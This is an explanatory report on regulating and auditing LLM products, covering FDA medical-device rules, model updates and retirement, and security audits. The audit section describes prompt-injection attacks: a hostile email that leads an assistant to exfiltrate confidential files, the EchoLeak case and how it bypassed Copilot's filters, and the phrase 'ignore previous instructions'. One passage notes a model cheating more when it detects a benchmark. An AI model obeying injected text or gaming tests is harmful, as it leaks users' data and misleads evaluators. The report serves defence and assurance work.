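Passing an exam also differs from helping a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to identify a likely condition and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

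The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the LLMs.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with LLMs did no better than the control group on either task. The LLMs alone did very well at naming conditions but chose the wrong course of action in more than 40% of cases. But the 60-point drop in the first column came from the conversation, in which participants left out details that the written description contained and often did not adopt the LLM's correct suggestions.

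The three models were old by December 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a case, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The exact figures may therefore not hold for a current product.

The study is still strong evidence against using exam scores to judge a patient-facing product. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. An LLM can play thousands of simulated patients at low cost, but these may volunteer facts that real patients forget to mention. Under the FDA's approach, benchmarking could therefore miss the largest source of error in an app for the public. Clinical confirmation would catch it only if the maker tested the app with people like its eventual users.

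### Accepting more uncertainty before marketing

Thorough clinical testing is slow, and even 3,000 conversations would leave rare failures undiscovered. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in MedTech Dive) in return for robust monitoring once a device is on sale. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), existing FDA guidance already allowed this exchange, but the agency's device centre has been reluctant to use it.

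Monitoring has advantages over a laboratory test. It covers actual patients using their own wording, and there is no artificial test for the model to detect. It can also produce far more data. If an app passed 3,000 trial conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. Another 300,000 conversations in use without a failure would lower that limit to about 1 in 100,000.

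This calculation works only if the maker finds out about every failure. If monitoring detects a fraction s of them, the upper limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

A system that catches one failure in five would therefore support a claimed failure rate no lower than 1 in 20,000 from the same 300,000 conversations, and one that catches none would support no claim. The automated check on the coffee-ordering agent in Singapore missed every defect in one batch, so a maker could easily end up with a system that catches nothing. Makers would have to measure s, for example by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations in full.

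Patients also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, those 300,000 conversations would include about 300 failures. That might be acceptable for an app that books check-ups, since staff would notice most mistakes and could correct them. It would be much harder to justify for an app that changes insulin doses. The grid could help the FDA decide where the exchange makes sense, but the agency would also have to consider how quickly people would notice a failure, which neither axis measures.

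### Responses from industry, clinicians and patients

The FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all responded, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, supported the grid in principle. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) called the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asked the FDA to refine them. The Chamber wanted the agency to use the grid to inform risk management and expectations about evidence, and to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. It warned that a badly calibrated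 framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asked the FDA to draw on the experience of the providers who have to fit these products into clinical work.

Manufacturers and clinicians had disagreed in an earlier round of comments, after an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2024. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that the agency's existing powers over devices, before and after they go on sale, were sufficient. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its approval pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

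UpDoc's clearance supports AdvaMed's position for a product that keeps its LLM out of the medical decision. The radiologists' position is stronger for software that writes whole reports, because comparing that software with older detection programs would miss many of the errors it could make.

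## Changes to an approved system and to the supplier's model beneath it

Test results apply to the version tested. If an app passes 3,000 test conversations in March and its supplier replaces the language model in April, the March results are weak evidence about the app patients use in May.

Most assurance rules handle changes by tying approval to one version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. The agency's older recall figures support this caution, since most of the software defects in them came from changes made after release.

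### What a change triggers

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) restates the ordinary rule for medical devices. The maker of a device with a 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for high-risk devices with premarket approval, for which any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement to the original application. The maker records smaller changes in its own quality system and, if the device has premarket approval, includes them in its periodic reports to the FDA. The maker is the first to judge which kind of change it is making.

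Aircraft software developers have to analyse which requirements, code and tests a change affects, and then repeat the affected checks. Banks have more freedom because Federal Reserve guidance lets them base the timing of a new validation partly on how often and how much a model changes, but that guidance doesn't cover generative AI.

In the European Union, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider described the change in advance during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules. As long as both sets of rules apply, a device maker may therefore have to judge the same change by two different tests.

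### What counts as a change

A change to conventional software usually means new code, which a version-control system records. An LLM-based system can also change in other ways. Suppose a clinic uses a tool that reads referral letters and lists each patient's current medicines.

| Change | Example | Possible result | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Further training on corrected lists | The tool gets better at common drugs and worse at rare ones | Maker or supplier |
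| Edited instruction | "List current medicines" becomes "List all medicines mentioned" | The list includes a drug the patient stopped years ago | Maker |
| New document source | The tool can now search a guide to standard doses | It copies the standard dose instead of the patient's | Maker or clinic |
| New tool | The system can save its list to the patient's record | A wrong list enters the record before anyone reads it | Maker |
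| Silent update | A different model answers under the same name | The tool starts leaving out units | Supplier |
| Retirement | The supplier switches off the tested version | The maker has to move to a model it has not tested | Supplier |

The edited instruction can alter every list the tool produces, but because it is only a few words of English, a busy team could easily treat it as a correction to the documentation. An engineer who changes conventional code can trace which functions depend on it. This isn't possible for a sentence in an LLM's instructions, so the maker has to rerun tests on the whole tool.

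The FDA hasn't decided how to treat these changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options in the agency's August discussion paper that range from keeping an internal record to obtaining FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The FDA also seeks views on how makers should detect and evaluate changes by a supplier. Lenz observes that the device quality rules require new verification when the maker changes the design, but a generative AI device may drift without a distinct change. If a supplier updates its model without notice, the maker's own files could still be identical to the ones the FDA reviewed.

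Makers can prevent most silent updates by version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that always leads to the latest one. But the supplier can still change the computers and software that run the model. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three faults in this software had made some of its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks, which could have affected even customers who had pinned a version. At the worst point, one fault sent 16 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server.

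### Measured differences between versions

In the best-known measurements, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person reading the answer would hardly notice those marks, but they would break a program that ran the answer automatically.

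Those models are now very old, and newer versions often improve. In the small 2026 experiment on cheating described in the previous section, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1 but was much more sensitive to a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. A tester who had found that such hints made little difference to Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2. A new version may therefore require new test methods as well as rerunning the old tests.

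### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get the FDA's agreement to future changes when it applies to sell the device. The maker can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, and Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The FDA lists an August 2025 version of its guidance as final. It has the same three parts as the December 2024 version, which explains them in detail.

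Suppose a program looks for suspicious spots on lung scans from two brands of scanner, and its maker wants to add a third brand later. The plan would begin by describing this change and the performance the maker expects. The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. The maker also has to state how often it expects to make changes, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

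The second part is the modification protocol, which covers data, retraining, testing and the release of the update. For the new scanner, the maker would use the protocol to specify how many scans it will collect, from which hospitals, and how experts will decide the right answer for each one. The maker has to keep the test scans separate from the training scans. It sets the pass mark in advance and compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one. Without the comparison with the original, a series of small declines could go unnoticed. If the new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and abandon the change.

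The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Adding a scanner and retraining the program to find smaller spots might each be harmless alone, but together they could produce many false alarms on the new scanner's grainier images.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the developers had to check that the new version was not materially worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

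A plan can't cover a change to a device's intended use, and it will rarely cover a change in the patients or conditions the device is for. A maker will generally need a new application to change the plan itself. The FDA generally treats a device as adulterated and misbranded if its maker departs from the plan, and can respond by seizing products or seeking a court order.

Plans also can't gradually lower the standard for other companies' products. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

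### Whether a plan could cover a new language model

A plan of this kind suits a maker that trains its own model and knows roughly what changes it will make next. A maker that relies on a hosted LLM may not know when the next version will arrive or how it will differ. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes this problem and says that changes to instructions and document searches may also be hard to specify in advance. A maker that relies on a hosted LLM would want permission for something close to "unrestricted model replacement", which *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not give.

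The maker could try to define the change by its tests, with a plan that allows any later model from the same supplier if it passes a fixed set of medical cases. The FDA's guidance offers some support for this, saying that more comprehensive testing may justify a broader set of changes. But the FDA also asks for details of retraining and of changes to the model's architecture, which the supplier may keep secret. A plan that named one backup model, already tested with the maker's own instructions, would be easier to defend. The maker could also switch to that backup if the supplier withdrew the first model.

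Few AI medical devices have predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. If both counts were complete, 2023 and 2025 would have had only 15 plans between them, so the two groups of researchers probably selected devices or identified plans differently. On either count, most makers of AI devices still depend on the ordinary rules for significant changes.

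The European Commission has proposed adding similar plans to the EU's device rules. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the plans would help only with changes a maker can anticipate when applying for approval, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them.

### Parts that the buyer cannot inspect

Assurance rules have long had to allow for components from outside suppliers. IEC 62304, the software standard for medical devices, requires makers that use "software of unknown provenance" to plan how they will evaluate upgrades and deal with obsolete components, so it already provides for the retirement of a model. But it leaves makers to evaluate upgrades with whatever information the supplier provides.

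The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate suppliers' models too, even if they can't see the code or data. A bank can do this itself or use an outside party, and should then monitor the results. It should also consider risks that affect several models at once because they share data, assumptions or methods. This advice would be useful to a bank with ten tools built on one hosted LLM, since a bad update could damage all ten at the same time. However, the guidance excludes generative AI, so the bank would be following it voluntarily.

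In a SOC 2 security audit, a company can have its auditor leave out a subcontractor's controls, which is called a carve-out. The report names the type of service the subcontractor provides and lists the controls the company assumes the subcontractor has in place. The company's customers can ask for the subcontractor's own report, which may carve out another subcontractor.

These arrangements are sensible for a data centre's locks or a database with well-understood behaviour, since no customer could inspect every component of a modern product. The arrangements suit an LLM less well because its behaviour depends on the combination of model, instructions and documents, and each company may have evidence about only one of the three.

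For the medicine-list tool, the model developer might test general medical knowledge, and the cloud company's auditor might check who can log in. The toolmaker might test its product on the model available in January, and the clinic might confirm that it has received documents from all three. If the developer replaces the model in June, those records can all still be accurate even though no one has tested the new model with the toolmaker's instructions on a real referral letter.

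None of the rules states that a supplier's documents are sufficient assurance. The FDA holds the device maker responsible for the finished product, and the Federal Reserve expects banks to keep monitoring the models they use. But a company can answer many of an inspector's questions with a supplier's document, and the rules don't require the supplier to rerun its customers' tests before updating its model. The company that builds a tool on the model is best placed to test the two together, provided it learns of the change in time.

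### A confidential file for foundation models

The FDA's discussion paper suggests that the agency could get more information from suppliers if foundation model developers voluntarily sent it confidential master files about their models. With a developer's permission, device makers could refer to its file in their own applications. The agency already accepts such files for other components. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the model developer to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The capsule maker may want to keep its recipe from the drug company, but the FDA needs to know it to assess the drug.

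Hall Render lists what a file could contain, including the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failure modes and its results for different groups of patients. The file could also record the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. One file could support many applications, so reviewers wouldn't have to ask every device maker the same questions about the same model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

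The comparison with capsules is imperfect because a capsule maker can keep the same recipe for decades, while a model developer may replace its product within a year and would have to update the file each time. Confidentiality also limits the benefit to device makers. The FDA's reviewers could read about a known failure, but the device maker, who has to design protection against it, might never see the details.

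The FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information and, according to Innolitics, asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer that earns most of its money from programmers and office workers may see little reason to prepare one for a few device makers. It might also worry about revealing where its training data came from, or about promising advance notice of updates, which could delay an urgent security fix. Innolitics thinks some developers could use such disclosures to attract medical customers. That seems plausible for a supplier that specialises in healthcare, but less so for the largest suppliers, whose models device makers will probably want anyway.

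The FDA also asks how device makers could protect themselves through contracts and technical controls. A contract could require notice of updates and continued access to the old version. As a technical control, Innolitics has suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch changes that the supplier hasn't announced. This would quickly reveal a collapse in accuracy or a new output format, but it would be much worse at detecting a small decline. With 100 cases a night, a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent would mean about seven errors instead of five, which could easily be chance.

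### When the supplier retires the model

Suppose the medicine-list tool gets 95 per cent of letters entirely right, and the supplier announces that it will retire the underlying model. The maker decides that it must be able to detect a fall to 93 per cent with the replacement. For a clinic that handles 1,000 letters a month, that fall would mean 20 more wrong lists each month.

The usual statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally accurate. The maker also wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If each version reads a different set of letters, the number of letters per version is

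n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. With 0.95 and 0.93, n is about 2,200.

The maker can reduce this number by giving both versions the same letters. Letters that both get right, or both get wrong, then reveal nothing about which is better. If d is the share of letters that only one version gets right, the formula becomes approximately

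n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the new version makes new mistakes on 3 per cent of letters and corrects old ones on 1 per cent, d is 4 per cent and the maker needs about 780 letters. The table assumes that a pharmacist takes five minutes to grade each answer.

| Test | Different letters needed | Answers to grade | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate letters for each version | 4,400 | 4,400 | 367 hours |
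| Same letters, only one version right on 6% | 1,180 | 2,360 | 197 hours |
| Same letters, only one version right on 4% | 780 | 1,560 | 130 hours |

Suppliers' notice periods can be shorter than this work requires. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, though it gave about six months for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before withdrawing a preview of GPT-4.5. A pharmacist working 40 hours a week would need just over nine weeks, or slightly more than 60 days, for the largest test in the table. Using the same letters would cut that to between three and five weeks, but the maker also has to adapt its instructions to the new model and, if the model fails, fix the problem and test again.

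Regulatory review could take longer than the tests. The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app 85 days after receiving the application. A maker that needed a new clearance for the replacement model could therefore miss a 60-day deadline even if it applied on the first day. It would then have to switch the tool off or risk breaking the law by using the replacement model without clearance.

Even the largest test in the table might miss the errors that matter most. If the old version left out a life-saving drug in 1 letter in 1,000 and the new one did so in 2 in 1,000, the maker would need about 23,500 letters per version to detect the difference with the same power. Grading them all would take one pharmacist almost two years. The maker could instead collect letters with unusual or dangerous drugs and test those more heavily. This would be a better use of the pharmacist's time, but it wouldn't estimate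 the error rate in ordinary use.

An LLM grader could also save time, but the maker would have to measure the grader's mistakes separately on each version, as Fiedler recommends.

The maker can avoid much of the rush by testing each new model when the supplier releases it, instead of waiting for a retirement notice. It could also run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on its own computers. It could then keep the model for as long as it likes, but would have to operate and secure it itself.

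### The risks of a frozen model

A fixed model can become less safe as the world around it changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that shifts in patients, medical practice and measuring equipment gradually reduce such a model's accuracy. It adds that the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to keep their models fixed after launch. With a fixed model, the medicine-list tool might fail to recognise a drug released after the model was trained, or remain vulnerable to prompt injection attacks that a newer version would resist.

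This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every change. The old recall figures include defects that changes introduced, but not patients harmed because a maker delayed an improvement.

Still, the argument supports tested updates better than automatic ones. A newer model may recognise more drugs but also leave out more doses, and the maker can't learn that from the supplier's general test scores. The maker can sometimes change a smaller part of the system instead of the model. For example, it could keep the same model and update a separate list of drug names every month, with a conventional program flagging any listed name that appears in a letter but not in the tool's output. That would deal with new drugs, but not with a security weakness in the model.

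For a larger update, the maker could run both versions on the same incoming letters for a few weeks while the clinic kept using the old one. A pharmacist would first check the letters on which the versions disagreed, then a sample of those on which they agreed, because both could have left out the same drug.

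## Security certificates and attacks through text

A clinic that wants a tool for reading referral letters will probably ask for the maker's security certificates long before it asks how often the tool leaves out a drug. The usual ones are SOC 2 (technically a report, not a certificate) and ISO 27001, plus FedRAMP if the buyer is a US federal agency. They were designed for conventional services, where an outsider has to break in or steal a password to reach the data. An LLM that reads messages from outsiders gives them another way to reach the data, through the text of those messages.

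### What the auditor examines

SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on the company's description of its system and the design of its controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

The accountant measures the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, written for the compliance software company Secureframe, that the 61 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only the 33 security criteria are compulsory. The audited company adds other categories according to what it promises customers, and it designs its own controls. Each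 criterion comes with "points of focus", which suggest what an auditor might consider, but the accounting firm Baker Tilly notes in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that a company's controls don't have to address every one.

ISO 27001 applies to a management system, meaning the way an organisation identifies its security risks, decides what to do about them and checks that it did so. The organisation defines the scope, assesses the risks and compares its chosen controls with a reference list of 93, and it must explain any it leaves out. An independent certification body reviews the documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

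FedRAMP leaves suppliers less choice. Its traditional route draws controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue, and the number required depends on how much harm a breach could do. A service at the moderate level has to meet 323 controls. An independent assessor tests the service before a federal agency authorises its use.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
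| Subject | Controls over a service | A system for managing security | A cloud service |
| Who sets the scope | The company | The company | The supplier, within federal rules |
| Who picks the controls | The company, to meet the AICPA's criteria | The company, based on its own risk assessment | The government |
| Result | An accountant's report | A certificate | An authorisation |

A company that sells both payroll software and an LLM assistant could have only the payroll software audited, then display the SOC 2 logo on a website that advertises both. It may have an honest reason for limiting the audit, such as an assistant that still changes every week. The audit can also exclude the supplier that runs the company's language model. In either case, the accountant's opinion may be correct, but a buyer has to read the system description to find out whether it applies to the assistant.

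### One control in an email assistant

Suppose a law firm uses an LLM assistant that reads employees' email, searches their files and drafts replies. The assistant's maker has a sensible control that lets the assistant open only what the employee using it is allowed to open. For a Type II report, an auditor might test that control as follows.

| What the auditor checks | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
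| The maker has written the rule down | An approved access policy | Pass |
| The software enforces it | A test user asks for a colleague's mailbox, and the system refuses | Pass |
| Managers approve new users | Approvals for 25 of the year's 400 new accounts | Pass |
| Staff close old accounts | Closure records for 25 of 60 people who left | Pass |
| Someone reviews who has access | Four signed quarterly reviews | Pass |

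The samples can miss faults. If managers had failed to approve 20 of the 400 accounts, an auditor who checked 25 would still have about a 27 per cent chance of finding none of the 20. A larger sample would reduce that chance.

Suppose an outsider emails one of the lawyers what looks like an ordinary enquiry, but the message includes text telling the assistant to find confidential documents and send their contents to the sender. When the lawyer asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant reads this text along with everything else and may follow it. If it does, it opens only files that the lawyer is allowed to open. Nobody has stolen a password, and the access log shows the lawyer's assistant opening those files.

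Every test in the table would still pass even if the auditor sampled all 400 accounts. The tests show which accounts can open a file, but not whose instructions an account is following. Auditors of older software seldom had to check that separately, because an outsider who could only send email couldn't operate the recipient's account without tricking the recipient or exploiting a bug.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

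Security auditors have dealt with a similar attack, called SQL injection. Someone types a database command into a web form that expects something like a surname, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by using parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data, and an auditor can check whether they did.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Databases distinguish instructions from data, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction. LLMs make no such distinction, so David C thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

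David C prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", an established computer security term for a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", so its operator has to limit what it can do when confused.

Filters help less than they appear to. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will miss many attacks, because an attacker can word a hostile instruction in endless ways. Even a filter that stops 99 per cent of hostile emails will probably fail against someone who sends several hundred different ones. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

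Ordinary software around the model provides more reliable protection. David C recommends a rule, proposed by the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The law firm's assistant could summarise an outsider's email, but the surrounding software would stop it from opening files or sending anything until it had finished.

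An auditor could test this safeguard well by conventional means, such as sending an email from outside, checking that the software had switched off the assistant's tools, and looking for ways to bypass the restriction. The email's wording wouldn't affect the result, because the LLM wouldn't control whether the tools were switched off. David C also recommends keeping records of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls can be an early warning.

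The strict rule makes the assistant less useful. A lawyer may want it to read a client's question, find the relevant contract and draft an answer, and the rule forbids that combination. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, whose work David C cites, found a less restrictive compromise. In their design, one LLM plans the work from the user's request alone, another reads the untrusted text without access to any tools, and ordinary software controls where information can go. An agent built this way completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. That is a small loss for a law firm, though a supplier competing on convenience might not accept it.

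### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a product with security certificates is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's work files and messages. An attacker only had to send an email. Security researchers call it a zero-click flaw because the victim did not have to click on anything. According to Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, the attacker could reach data including Outlook emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

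Researchers at the security company Aim found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let attackers extract data, and told Microsoft privately in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in real attacks.

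Microsoft 365 already had SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate. In March 2025, between Aim's report and the fix, Microsoft also announced certification for Copilot under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. This doesn't mean that the auditors made a mistake, because none of these standards requires a product to be free of flaws. They do expect a company to have a process for receiving reports of flaws and repairing them. Microsoft's process led to a fix before any known harm, although it took four months, which is a long time for a flaw this serious.

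*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how the attack got past a filter for injected instructions and a step that removed links from Copilot's answers. The data could then leave through a Microsoft service that Copilot's rules allowed. An auditor who checked whether Microsoft had such protections would have found them all, but someone had to attack the whole product, as Aim did, to discover that they failed together.

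The case study presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack of its kind on an LLM product in real use. Willison was less surprised because he had seen the same pattern in a dozen products, though in those the victim had to click. He calls the conditions behind it the "lethal trifecta": an LLM system can reach private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. A buyer can check for all three without knowing anything about the model, and the law firm's assistant meets them all.

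### New criteria for AI

Standards bodies have begun to add AI to these audits. How much the audits matter for the email assistant depends on whether someone has to attack it and record the result or only has to show that the company has a procedure.

| Adaptation | Date | Does it test behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Published December 2023 | No, it covers process |
| NIST's control overlays | Proposed August 2025 | Mostly process, though some controls call for attacks on the system |
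| FedRAMP's priority for AI | Announced August 2025 | No, it changes the order of review |
| Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines | June 2026 | Mostly process, with some attention to test results |
| AICPA's proposed SOC 2 criteria | October 2026, in draft | Mostly process |
| SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1 | October 2026 | Partly, through attacks on the agent |

ISO 42001 works much like ISO 27001. An organisation has to assess its AI systems' risks and possible effects on people, and choose controls from a reference list or justify leaving them out. The list includes testing and monitoring, but the organisation decides what to test and what counts as passing. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that someone is responsible for the assistant and has thought about prompt injection, but it doesn't show how many attacks the assistant resisted.

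An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. In its August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Overlays are a sensible way to extend FedRAMP and similar schemes, because agencies and assessors already know the catalogue. Most of its controls concern areas like access, records and training. But it also includes penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and an overlay could require them to try hostile emails.

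FedRAMP's assessors already run penetration tests, so the programme comes closer to testing behaviour than an ordinary SOC 2 examination. Its AI track added little to that testing. FedRAMP said it would prioritise chat assistants meant for routine use by federal workers, with conditions including single sign-on, role-based access and the protection of agency data. Agencies may get these products sooner, but a faster review is not evidence that an assistant resists hostile text.

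The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are more specific about LLMs. The alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to verify that a model developer has technical defences against manipulated prompts, including ones in other languages or in images. Auditors should also confirm that the developer regularly hires people to attack the model, documents what they find and improves the defences. They are supposed to check that the developer measures how well its defences work and retests a model after repairing it. This goes beyond paperwork, but the auditors don't carry out attacks themselves, and the guidelines don't set a success rate for the defences. The guidelines also apply to model developers, while many of the risks in an email assistant come from the tools that another company connects to the model.

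### The AICPA's draft

SOC 2 auditors still use criteria from 2017, with points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a replacement. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that comments close on January 15, 2027, and that the new version would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, with earlier use allowed. A SOC 2 report that a buyer receives in early 2027 will therefore almost certainly be based on the old criteria.

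The draft has 50 criteria instead of 61. None is specifically about AI, but Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found references to AI in the points of focus for 17 of them. Prompt injection and AI tools that employees use without permission both come under access controls. Another point of focus covers outside components, including AI models and the connections through which software calls them. An auditor could use it to ask a toolmaker how it evaluates a new version of its supplier's model, a question many companies would find hard to answer.

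A company would still not have to satisfy each point of focus separately, and the AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI. Under the new criteria, one auditor might therefore accept an email assistant's written policy on prompt injection, while another might want to see the results of attacks on the same assistant. Fitzgerald expects auditors to use the points of focus to shape their tests, so they will probably ask more questions about AI, even though the draft requires few particular answers.

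The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria for the company's own description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For LLM products, these changes could be as useful as the new points of focus. If companies had to state whether an assistant reads text from outsiders and which tools it can use while reading it, buyers could spot the lethal trifecta for themselves.

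*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, the company's standard for agents. AIUC-1 calls for repeated adversarial tests of the agent itself, so of the new schemes this one comes closest to measuring behaviour. The company also arranges insurance for agents, and insurers pay for failures that the tests miss, so it has a reason to want accurate tests, though it earns money from certification too.

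### What auditors promise and what buyers infer

SOC 2 auditors never claimed to certify how a model behaves, which is a good answer to the complaint that SOC 2 misses attacks through text. They also don't certify that employees will never fall for a fraudulent email, yet people still find SOC 2 useful. Giving an opinion on whether an LLM's summaries are accurate would also require skills that few accountants have.

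This answer is convincing for confabulation. A company that wants an auditor to check whether its outputs are right can add the processing integrity category, which covers whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. If the company leaves that category out, a careful reader of the report can see the omission.

The answer is weaker for prompt injection. The compulsory part of SOC 2 covers security, including protection against unauthorised disclosure, and if a hostile email makes an assistant hand over confidential files, that is plainly a security failure. The comparison with employees also has limits, since an attacker can practise on a copy of the same assistant until an attack works. The accounting firm KPMG lists the security and confidentiality of AI among the considerations for SOC reports when AI is relevant to the system or to what the company has promised. So auditors can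 address the problem under the existing criteria, even if many companies haven't given them a control to test.

Buyers appear to infer more from audit reports than auditors promise. Chio, who runs Coverbase, describes procurement teams that demand a SOC 2 report, feel reassured once they have it and look no further. Singh (2026), in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, describes a scenario in which an AI assistant has the necessary certificates and passes a security team's trial questions. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal its hidden instructions in a casual conversation. Singh wants reviewers to spend less time on policies and more on stress-testing behaviour.

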